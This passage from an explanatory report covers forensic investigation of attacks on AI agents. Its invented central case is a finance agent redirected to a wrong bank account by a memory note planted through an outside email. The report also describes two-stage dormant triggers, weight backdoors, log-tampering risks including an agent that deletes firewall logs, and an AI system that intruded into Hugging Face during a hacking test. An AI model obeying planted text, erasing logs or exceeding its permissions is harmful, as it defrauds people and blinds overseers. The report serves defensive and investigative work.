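| What did the agent do on 31 March? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
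| Which session and email produced the memory? | Only if the memory carries its own label | Yes | Yes |
| What did the email say? | No | Only if a copy survives elsewhere | Yes |
| Whose agents read the same email in September? | No | Yes, if the text was identical | Yes |

A hash can't be turned back into the email, but it lets an investigator who finds a copy, perhaps in a mail archive, confirm that the agent read exactly that text. It can also link sessions in which the agent read the same text, but an attacker can break that link by changing one word per recipient. Recording the sender and the bank account mentioned in the email would still connect those sessions.

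Full logs contain 20,000 people's emails, documents and questions, which is a stronger reason to delete them early than storage cost. Storage is fairly inexpensive. If a full record takes 200 kilobytes, the company's roughly 200,000 sessions a day come to about 44 terabytes over three years, which would cost roughly 1,000 dollars a month at ordinary cloud prices. Hashes and provenance, at 2 kilobytes a session, take about 440 gigabytes over the same three years.

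But the risk is concentrated in the 50 people who can pay suppliers. They account for 0.25% of sessions, and three years of their full records would take about 110 gigabytes. There is a strong case for this company to keep those records for three years, along with the provenance of everyone else's sessions and the full record of any session that wrote to a memory that finance staff share.

### Making alterations visible

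A log is only useful if an investigator can trust that nobody changed it after the attack. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

$$h_i=H(h_{i-1}\,\|\,\text{entry}_i)$$

Suppose a log has 1,000 entries and an intruder changes the account number in entry 500. That entry no longer matches *h*₅₀₀. If the intruder corrects *h*₅₀₀, then *h*₅₀₁ no longer matches, and so on to the end. Anyone who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch.

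But an intruder who can rewrite the whole file can change an entry and recompute all the later hashes in a fraction of a second, leaving the chain consistent. The intruder can also delete entries from the end, because the shorter chain is still consistent.

To solve both problems, the logging system sends the latest hash and the number of entries every hour to somewhere the intruder doesn't control, such as an auditor or another company. Changing an older entry changes the final hash, so it no longer matches the outside copy, and a missing entry makes the count wrong. If the last copy was sent at 3 p.m., an intruder who breaks in at 3:40 p.m. can rewrite only the entries logged since 3 p.m. without causing a mismatch.

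Checking a single entry against the outside copy is slow with a chain, because the checker needs every entry in between. With a Merkle tree, the structure that transparency logs use for software releases, the checker needs to be given only about 20 hashes (640 bytes) to check one entry among a million, and 25 to check one of the quarter's 18 million sessions. The company can therefore prove to its bank that the record of one payment is unaltered without showing the bank anyone else's session.

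The people who run the agent should not also run the log. The Fannie Mae contractor had access to thousands of servers, and the script would have blocked the systems that monitored them. With separate administrators, an insider needs an accomplice or a second break-in to tamper with the log. The separation takes staff time and slows urgent searches.

The agent needs the same restriction. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a maintenance agent with broad permissions that is asked to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and does both. The guidance advises isolating agents so they can't write to logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs. OWASP adds that logs should carry cryptographic signatures. A signature ties an entry to the key used to sign it, but anyone who steals the key can sign false entries.

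### Events that never reach the log

These methods protect entries once the harness has written them, but they can't show that an entry was true or that the harness recorded everything. If a router changes an account number in the model's reply, the harness will log the altered reply as the model's own. If a payment tool substitutes the number, the log will show the correct one even though the payment used another. And if nothing records an event, the chain will have no break to show that it's missing.

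Microsoft 365 Copilot had a gap of this kind. When a user asked Copilot to summarise a file, the audit log normally recorded that Copilot had opened it. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio noticed that this entry was sometimes missing. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, a user could keep any file's entry out of the log by asking Copilot not to include a link to the file. This could also happen by accident.

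heise online's *AI assistant* describes the result as an empty log entry, and Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) places the fault in the contents of the audit events for files stored in SharePoint. The interaction left a trace, in other words, but the trace didn't identify the file. Counting entries would not have revealed the problem, and a hash chain would have preserved the incomplete entries perfectly.

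Microsoft told Korman that the full fix would arrive on 17 August and that it had no plans to inform customers. Korman published the details that month, adding that Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, had reported the same problem a year earlier. Companies that used Copilot before the fix may therefore have incomplete records and not know which ones are incomplete.

Korman found the gap while trying to generate log entries to test a product. Any company can look for such gaps deliberately by having a test account ask the agent to open a known file or pay a dummy supplier, phrasing the request in several ways, and checking that the log contains each action. Checking the log after a known action would also expose a gap that Datadog Security Labs found in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Some changes to agents' settings there did not produce the log events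 described in Microsoft's documentation.

A company can also compare the log with records that the agent and its harness don't control. If the bank lists 45,000 supplier payments for the quarter and the log has 44,875, the company has 125 payments to explain. Comparing account numbers as well as totals would catch a tool that logs one account number and pays another. This works well for payments because the bank keeps its own records, but nobody keeps an independent record of most files an agent reads.

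### What laws and standards require

The EU AI Act's Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works, but the article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match.

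Article 19 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply a system, to keep its logs, as Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including log retention and monitoring requirement* notes. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers, the organisations that use a system, must keep its logs for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. This duty covers only logs under the deployer's control, so a company whose vendor holds the logs needs a contract that gives it access.

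None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. A type of system already on the market by the relevant date stays exempt until its design changes significantly. Annex III covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, so an agent that pays suppliers probably falls outside it.

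OpenTelemetry's voluntary conventions come closest to a list of fields to log. They cover the agent's ID and version, the conversation, the model requested and the model the server reports. They leave out the system prompt and the messages unless the company switches them on. The spring 2026 version still had the status "Development", and the fields have changed quickly. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists additions in successive versions, including details of tool calls and document retrieval. Software built for version 1.36 or earlier is supposed to keep its old format by default, so a company may have to switch on the newer fields even after an update.

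OWASP lists "repudiation and untraceability" among its threats to agents, meaning that nobody can trace an action or hold anyone to account for it. In one of its scenarios, an attacker manipulates a financial system's records so that unauthorised transactions are recorded incompletely or not at all. On 1 May, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with the US National Security Agency and others. The guidance goes furthest on identity, recommending that each agent have its own cryptographic keys.

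| Source | Identity | Time |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | No field specified for most systems | No field specified for most systems |
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Not covered | Retention; at least six months for deployers |
| OpenTelemetry | Agent and conversation; no required or recommended field for the user | Start and end of each operation, without the user's time zone |
| OWASP | "Enriched metadata", with no list of fields | No format |
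| Australian Cyber Security Centre | A unique identity for each agent; logs of identity and privilege changes | No format or retention period |

A company could follow all of these recommendations and still be unable to identify an attack on finance staff. Logging the agent's identity is not enough when 20,000 people share the agent, and none of the sources explicitly recommends logging the date given to the model or the user's department at the time.

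### Detailed logs and privacy

Detailed logs are useful because nobody knows beforehand which detail will trigger the attack. If the company had not recorded job roles, it could not have discovered that every victim worked in accounts payable.

The argument against keeping a complete log is that it puts private emails, health questions and passwords in one place, where an intruder can steal them and a manager can use them to watch staff. EU data protection law allows a company to keep personal data only as long as it needs them for a stated purpose, and the European Union's recent changes to the AI Act confirm that this law still applies. datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, describes the Act's six months as a legal baseline for retention schedules. A company that wants to keep personal data for three years has to justify the remaining two and a half years itself. The day-200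 attack is a reasonable argument for keeping records of where memories came from that long, but a weak one for keeping every conversation.

Several designs reduce the conflict. The simplest is to store a session's metadata separately from its contents and restrict access to the contents more tightly. Microsoft does this with Copilot. According to Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*, the audit log deliberately holds only metadata, and investigators get the prompts through a separate legal-search tool. The log can also replace names with codes, while another department keeps the key. An analyst can then see that all the victims belonged to one group before anyone learns who they are. In a group of 50, however, a job role and a few session times may be enough to identify someone.

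Deletion seems to clash with a hash chain, since removing an entry breaks it. Encryption gets around this:

1. The harness encrypts each session's contents with a new random key.
2. It puts the encrypted text's hash in the chain, and stores the key elsewhere.
3. When the retention period ends, the company destroys the key.

The contents are then unreadable, even in old backups, but the chain still verifies. A company would need legal advice on whether this counts as deletion. The keys also become a new target for attackers, because destroying them destroys the evidence, so the company should require two people to approve the destruction of any key.

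Hashes kept for longer can also reveal the original data. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, so anyone with the log could hash them all within minutes and find the match. A keyed hash, which mixes a secret into the calculation, prevents this as long as the secret stays safe. The harness should never store passwords or access keys in readable form. A keyed hash is enough to show later which one an agent sent out.

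## Finding the trigger and the affected users after an incident

On 30 April 2027, Harlow Print asks the finance company why its March invoice is still unpaid. The log shows that the agent paid an account ending 4471, although the invoice gave one ending 8820. The activation window closed a month ago, so the agent now pays the right account whenever anyone tests it. An investigator can still look for the cause, working in this order:

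1. Preserve the exact state of the system.
2. Search for the same action across all users.
3. Describe who the victims are and when the incidents happened.
4. Form hypotheses about the trigger.
5. Test them by replaying the session.
6. Find where the condition sits.
7. Remove it, along with any copies.
8. Notify the people affected.

The company should call its bank before any of this, because the bank may still be able to recover the money.

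### Preserving the system

Repairs such as clearing the agent's memory or installing the latest version would destroy evidence, so the investigator should first stop all scheduled deletion and copy the memory, saved texts and logs. Matsuoka also recommends recording hashes of the model, its adapters and chat template, the standing instructions, the tools and the memory's search indexes, since the trigger condition could be in any of them. If a provider hosts the model, the company should ask it to keep that version available.

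The agent may still be dangerous in the meantime. Matsuoka therefore contains the agents first, by revoking their credentials, blocking outgoing connections, stopping them from synchronising their memories and making shared storage read-only. These measures work even if nobody knows the trigger, and they help stop the agent from overwriting its own notes. However, clerks have to pay suppliers by hand until the company restores access.

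### Searching for the same action

A lone complaint is worth investigating, even though most single wrong payments are probably agent mistakes that involve no attacker, because checking for others takes little work. A script can compare the account number logged for each of the quarter's 45,000 supplier payments with the one on the invoice. It should look for any mismatch, not just for the account ending 4471, since the attacker may have used a different account for each victim. It should also compare the bank's records with the invoices, in case a tool changed the number after the harness logged it.

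The wrong number can help show whether the error was an accident. An agent that used the wrong number by accident would probably have taken it from elsewhere in its context, such as another supplier's account. If 4471 appears only in a note that came from an outside email, an accident is unlikely.

The investigator should also list everyone whose agent read that email or holds a note derived from it, including people who lost no money. Those people's sessions show where the attack could have happened but didn't, which helps narrow down the trigger condition.

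### Comparing the victims with everyone else

Suppose a company has 20,000 employees, and its agent has sent files to an unknown address in the sessions of six of them. All six work in an office with 5% of the staff. If the incidents had struck employees at random, the chance of all six falling in that office would be

$$0.05^6\approx 1.6\times 10^{-8}$$

or 1.6 in 100 million. But the investigator didn't pick that office in advance. They compared the victims by department, job, location, type of computer and so on, and noticed the office because it matched. About 140 such attributes, taken singly and in pairs, make nearly 10,000 groups. If each of *N* groups holds a share *s* of the users, the number of groups that would contain all *k* victims by chance is, on average,

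$$E=N s^k$$

With six victims and 10,000 groups, *E* is 0.00016, so chance would produce such a match in about one investigation in 6,400. The finding remains significant after accounting for the number of groups searched. With three victims, the chance of a match for any one group is only 1.25 in 10,000, but *E* is 1.25, so the investigator should expect to find about one matching group even if the attack has nothing to do with any of the groups.

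The number of victims needed depends on the size of the group. This table requires *E* to be at most 0.05, again with 10,000 groups:

| Share of users in the group | Victims needed, all in the group |
|---|---|
| 50% | 18 |
| 20% | 8 |
| 5% | 5 |
| 1% | 3 |
| 0.1% | 2 |

The comparison still works if one of the six incidents is an unrelated accident. The chance that at least five of the six fall in a 5% group is about 1.8 in a million, which gives an *E* of 0.02. If only four of the six are in the group, *E* rises to 0.86 and the match is weak evidence.

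The comparison must include only people who could have been victims. Only 50 clerks at the finance company can pay suppliers, so every wrong payment will involve one of them, whether or not the attacker targeted finance. The investigator has to compare the affected clerks with the rest of the 50, allowing for how many payments each one makes. A clerk who made six wrong payments should count as one victim, because a single poisoned note could have caused them all.

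Timing can be more revealing. If payments were spread evenly over the quarter's 360 six-hour periods, three wrong payments would land in the same period by chance about once in 130,000 times. But real payments bunch together at the end of a quarter. If a tenth of them go out on the afternoon of 31 March, three wrong payments would all land there by chance once in 1,000 times.

### When there are too few incidents

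The attacker controls how many victims there are, and an attacker who wants one large payment may leave investigators only one incident to work from. Among 10,000 groups that each contain 5% of users, about 500 will include that victim, and no calculation can identify which of them the attacker targeted.

A single date also fits many possible trigger rules. The Harlow Print payment took place on Wednesday 31 March, which was the last day of a quarter, the last day of a month and 200 days after the agent wrote the note. The condition could be any of these or none of them.

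The investigator can get around the shortage by drawing a hypothesis from other evidence. Suppose the email that planted the note was addressed to the accounts payable team, which makes up 5% of the people who could have been affected. The investigator then has one group to test instead of 10,000, and three victims in that group would be strong evidence. This works only if the investigator chooses the group before looking at who the victims are.

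Blocked attempts count as incidents too, even though nobody lost money. A tool vendor can combine reports from many customers if they are willing to share them. A company with only one incident can replay it to produce more observations.

### Replaying the session with one change at a time

The company can reuse its set-up for paired tests, with the clerk's account and the clock at 14:12 on 31 March. It adds the memory as it stood that day and the saved invoice email. It then runs the clerk's request ten times without changes and ten more times for each change it wants to test. The results might look like this:

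| What changes | Runs that pay the account ending 4471 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 |
| The date becomes 30 March | 0 of 10 |
| The date becomes 1 April | 0 of 10 |
| The user's department becomes legal | 0 of 10 |
| The note from September is missing | 0 of 10 |
| Another company's model replaces the original | 7 of 10 |
| The old memory search replaces the new one | 0 of 10 |

In this invented case, the attack needs the note, the date and the department, but not the original model. The last row shows how an investigator could be misled. Only one-tenth of the staff have the new memory search, and all the victims would be in that group. An investigator who only compared the groups could blame the new search and withdraw it. The attack would stop, but the note would still be in memory.

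Ten runs are enough here because the attack is reliable. If the changed version still succeeded 80% of the time, ten clean runs in a row would happen about once in 10 million times. At the 17.8% success rate of some text attacks, ten clean runs would happen 14% of the time.

Changing one thing at a time can also miss a cause. If either of two notes is enough to redirect the payment, removing just one of them has no effect, so both look harmless when tested separately. The investigator can avoid this by removing every suspect note and then restoring them one by one.

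A replay can also show at which step the run went wrong. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) gives the example of a support agent that reads a planted instruction, decides to issue a refund and then makes the call that issues it. The call only carries out the earlier decision. Shah's program returns to each step, lets the model choose again and continues from there, repeating this many times. The agent became committed to the outcome at the last step where a new choice still changes it. For failures that need two wrong steps together, the program averages each step's effect over many combinations of the others. In a simulated case, it attributed 0.44 and 0.45 of the failure to the two steps that caused it and almost none to the other step.

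The tests used simple simulations with known answers, so they provide little evidence about accuracy on long real sessions. But the alternative, asking a language model to read the transcript and name the step, works poorly. Shah cites a best accuracy of about 14% on one benchmark.

### What breaks a replay

A hosted model can answer the same request differently even at a temperature of 0. Shah attributes this to rounding differences that depend on how the provider groups requests. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns that fixing the random seed doesn't guarantee the same answer either. The investigator therefore has to compare how often the behavior occurs over many runs.

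Pages and files may have changed since the incident, so the replay should use the copies that the agent originally received. These are not always enough, because an agent that makes a different choice during the replay may request a page it never opened before. *Replayable Financial Agents* recommends deciding beforehand how to handle such requests and resetting the simulated systems between runs.

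Once an attack's time window has closed, setting the clock back to reproduce it has the same problem as setting it forward, because a vendor's server uses its own clock. For the company's own machines, *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a replay method with a strict mode that identifies code that reads the real clock.

If the provider has replaced the model since the incident, a replay that doesn't reproduce the attack is ambiguous. The trigger condition may have been in the old model's weights, or the new model may be better at ignoring planted text.

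Playing back recorded replies avoids some of these problems. According to *Repair or Resample?* (2026), playback can reconstruct a run without a deterministic model, provided the recording includes every model reply, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run. But playback can only repeat what happened, so investigators have to run the model again to find out what the agent would have done on 30 March.

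If the unchanged replay never produces the wrong payment, the agent may still be at fault, because the replay may be missing something that mattered. If a trusted copy of the right model never outputs 4471 when given exactly the recorded context, that suggests the problem is in the hosting service or a router.

### Tracing an action to the text behind it

A long session can contain hundreds of passages, too many to remove by hand. Once somebody has identified a bad output, several programs can search for the passage responsible. *TracLLM* (2025) splits the context into groups, measures how much each group contributes to the bad output, keeps the most influential groups and splits them again. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the model's attention, which shows which words the model weighed most heavily when it wrote the output.

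Both teams inserted a malicious instruction five times into documents averaging about 10,000 to 18,000 words. In the table, precision is the share of flagged passages that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious passages that were flagged.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one passage at a time | 17–21% | 13–18% | 3–8 minutes |
| *TracLLM* | 94–98% | 77–84% | 6–11 minutes |
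| Wang and colleagues | 96–99% | 78–85% | 19–44 seconds |

Removing one passage at a time did badly, probably because the other copies of the instruction still worked. The recall figures understate how well the two better methods did. Each method could name only five passages, but there were often more than five malicious ones because an instruction could be split across two.

These methods work best with access to the model's internals. For a closed model, Wang and colleagues suggest using an open model as a stand-in, but the two models may react to different passages.

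*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches for the exact words an attacker injected. On simulated banking tasks, it found 96% of the injected words, and removing what it found cut the attack's success rate from 65% to zero. On tasks in the messaging service Slack, it found only 73%, but the success rate still fell from 92% to 5%. The program starts only after somebody has flagged the text as contaminated. Wang and colleagues add that it would not work on planted falsehoods. One example is a note that falsely gives Harlow Print's account as 4471 and contains no instruction.

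Newer work follows an attack through a whole series of tool calls. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's written reasoning to link each call to the material that prompted it. It works out which actions the user's request allows, then starts from the harmful action and follows the unauthorised steps back to the injected outside text. In a test with 600 attacks hidden among 9,000 ordinary tool calls, it found the exact log line where the injected text came in for 94% of the attacks. In a comparison on 100 attacks, it also scored 94%, while seven alternatives scored 40–76%. One of these, the coding agent Codex, scored 70% when asked to investigate by itself.

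The program depends on the agent's reasoning to link calls, and accuracy fell from 91% to 74% when the researchers linked them by time order instead. The program examines only events after the user's latest request, so it would trace the Harlow Print payment to the note but not to the September email. An extension that continues into earlier sessions found the source in more than 85% of cases, but Yao and colleagues tested it on only 45 and draw no general conclusion.

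For poisoned memories, Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, automate the test that replays a session with one memory missing. They score each retrieved memory *m* as follows:

$$\text{influence}(m)=h(\text{original output})-h(\text{output without }m)$$

where *h* is a score for how harmful the output is. They combine this with a check for memories that contradict similar ones, then delete the worst. After a MINJA attack on a question-answering agent, this cut the success rate from 70% to zero with GPT-4o and from 70% to 10% with DeepSeek. Deleting the same number of memories at random made almost no difference. Tan and colleagues warn that the influence score may work less well when several poisoned memories support each other.

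If the attacker planted the condition in text, that passage may state the trigger, such as the date and the department. A backdoor in the weights leaves no such passage. The text that most influenced the agent would then probably be the line giving the date, which an investigator could easily overlook. A company that fine-tuned the model itself can look for the poisoned training data instead, and *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) compares ways to trace malicious code suggestions back to training files.

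### One trail of actions, several possible repairs

The investigator can't choose a repair from the tool calls alone, because a condition in any of several places could have produced them. This table pairs the resets recommended in Matsuoka's August 2026 analysis with the evidence that would point to each location:

| Location | Evidence | Reset |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The action recurs with clean memory and tools, and stops with a clean model | Replace the model and withdraw versions derived from it |
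| Memory | The action stops without the note and recurs with another model | Rebuild the memory from records of known origin |
| Tools and extensions | The account number changes after the model's call, or the code differs from the approved version | Uninstall the tool, rebuild the software around it and replace every credential it could reach |
| Transient input | The saved email causes the action in an otherwise clean session | Clear the context and quarantine the email |

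Chat templates and startup instructions need separate checks because replacing the model's weights may not change them. If the trigger condition is in a hosted service, the customer may have no evidence to inspect and so needs the provider's records.

A common mistake would be to replace the model and keep the poisoned memory. In the replay above, another company's model still paid the wrong account in seven runs out of ten. The mistake could go unnoticed, because a new model is a visible response and would pass any test run after 31 March. Configuration files have caused a similar problem. Matsuoka describes Mini Shai-Hulud, malware found in about 323 software packages in May 2026, which added a command, run at the start of a session, to coding agents' settings. Replacing the model or clearing the conversation would have left that command in place.

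### Removing every copy

The clean-up has to include notes derived from the original, such as the one the agent wrote after paying the Harlow Print invoice. Yang and colleagues also look for harmless entries that the agent has rewritten to include the payload. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that summaries, search indexes and copies can reintroduce the poisoned content after an apparent clean-up. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that a rollback covers only the derived entries that somebody has found.

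Asking an agent to forget a malicious memory is unreliable. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of harness, memory system and model. The malicious memory took hold in 84.2% of cases. When they asked the agents to clean up, only 56.1% of the poisoned cases ended with the malicious memory gone and all the required good ones intact. They judged this by the stored memory, not by what the agent reported.

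*memorywire* (2026) tested ways to clean a memory containing 30 poisoned entries and found that records of where each entry came from helped most. Filters that scan for suspicious content scored 0.036 on a scale where a perfect repair scores 1 and both doing nothing and wiping everything score 0. The filters did poorly because the poisoned entries were plausible false facts.

Deleting every poisoned memory may not undo the damage. In one case in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026), an agent kept giving the wrong answer after several methods had deleted all three poisoned memories. Recovering the right answer required rerunning the steps that had relied on them. The finance company would likewise have to check any supplier records and scheduled payments that the agent created from the note.

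The final test should repeat the memory search as well as the payment. Gao and colleagues' *MemPoison* experiments distinguish between removing a poisoned entry from the search results and deleting it from the store before searching again. In the second case, the search may return the next-best match, which could be a copy of the deleted entry.

### Attacks in two stages

Matsuoka describes attacks in which one text plants a rule and another sets it off:

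$$m_1=\text{Write}(m_0,r\mid s),\qquad a=\pi\bigl(x,t,\text{Retrieve}(m_1,t)\bigr)$$

The planting text adds a rule to the agent's memory, and the activating text later causes the agent to retrieve it. The agent then chooses its action based on the user's input, the activating text and the retrieved rule. Each text can look harmless alone, and they may arrive months apart from different senders. If an investigator finds and deletes only the activating email, the rule stays in memory and another email can activate it.

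The paper's worst case is a large group of agents that share a dormant rule and delete everything they can reach when a common trigger arrives. This can happen only if someone plants the rule, the rule survives, the trigger arrives, the agents have the authority to act, valuable targets are within reach, and containment and recovery fail. To reach many agents, the attacker can tamper with a shared release or plant the rule in the agents' memories later, and then broadcast the trigger. Alternatively, the attacker can let the agents infect each other.

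Matsuoka derives the smallest sets of things a defender could block to stop every route:

- any one of the six conditions;
- broadcasting the trigger, together with infection between agents;
- tampering with releases, planting rules later and infection between agents, all three together.

A payment system that refuses unapproved accounts helps a company that still doesn't know where the trigger condition is. It removes the agent's authority to pay those accounts whichever route the attack uses, whereas replacing the model deals with only one route. The proof assumes that the control is outside the agent's reach and that no action can bypass it.

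Matsuoka reviewed public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no case that completed the whole chain and no forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in a released model. Parts of the chain have occurred. In July 2025, an attacker got a destructive instruction into an official release of Amazon's Q Developer coding extension, but a syntax error stopped it from running. Given this record, it makes sense to examine memory, tools and recent input before the weights, although proof is also hardest to find in the weights.

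### Identifying the attacker

By now the investigator may know that a note in an outside email caused the agent to pay the wrong account, but this doesn't establish who sent the email. The sender's account may have been hacked, and the owner of the bank account may only be passing the money on. Jia and colleagues note that finding injected text in a product review can help identify the reviewer who posted it, but an account name is only a starting point.

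Signatures on memory entries don't solve this either. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) explains that a signature shows which authorised component wrote an entry, but not whether the entry is true. In the finance case, the agent wrote the note itself through its normal route. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) makes the same point about instructions that an agent picks up from a document and saves.

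As Matsuoka observes, different people may plant a condition, trigger it and profit from it. Someone may discover a planted condition in a public model and trigger it without having met the person who put it there. That someone gained from an attack is therefore weak evidence that they planted the condition.

An incident may have no human attacker. Matsuoka recounts the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The intruder was an OpenAI system taking a test of its hacking ability, and no person had directed the individual steps. Investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions. The system had used four outside accounts, one of them as a relay, so traffic from the relay would have pointed to someone else's account. A harmful action can also have an innocent cause. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) gives the example of an agent that breaks the refund rules because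 it remembers earlier praise for giving refunds.

The incident report should therefore state the cause and the suspected attacker separately, with the evidence for each. The company can remove the note and notify the victims before it knows who sent the email.

### Notifying people and closing the case

The company should tell Harlow Print and any other unpaid suppliers what happened, and tell the clerks that their approval screen did not show the account number. It should also warn everyone whose agent read the email or held a copy of the note, even if nothing went wrong for them. If the condition was in a shared tool or model, the vendor and its other customers also need to know. Each notice should give the dates, the action to look for and what the company still doesn't know.

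With only a few incidents, the company may be unable to tell whether the attacker targeted accounts payable or the London office. It should then notify both groups, because an unnecessary warning takes only a little time and a missed one could leave a victim's loss undiscovered.

The investigator should not close the case just because the activation window has ended. If the rule was "the last day of a quarter", the attack will return on 30 June. Before the company restores the agent's access to payments, the investigator should replay the session with that date and with dates that fit the other possible rules.

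A memory system can also drop the time limit from an instruction. Chen and colleagues give the example of a planted document with payment details valid only until 30 June. The agent saves the details without the expiry date and uses them for an invoice on 13 July. An attack meant to last one afternoon could likewise continue for as long as the saved instruction remains in memory.
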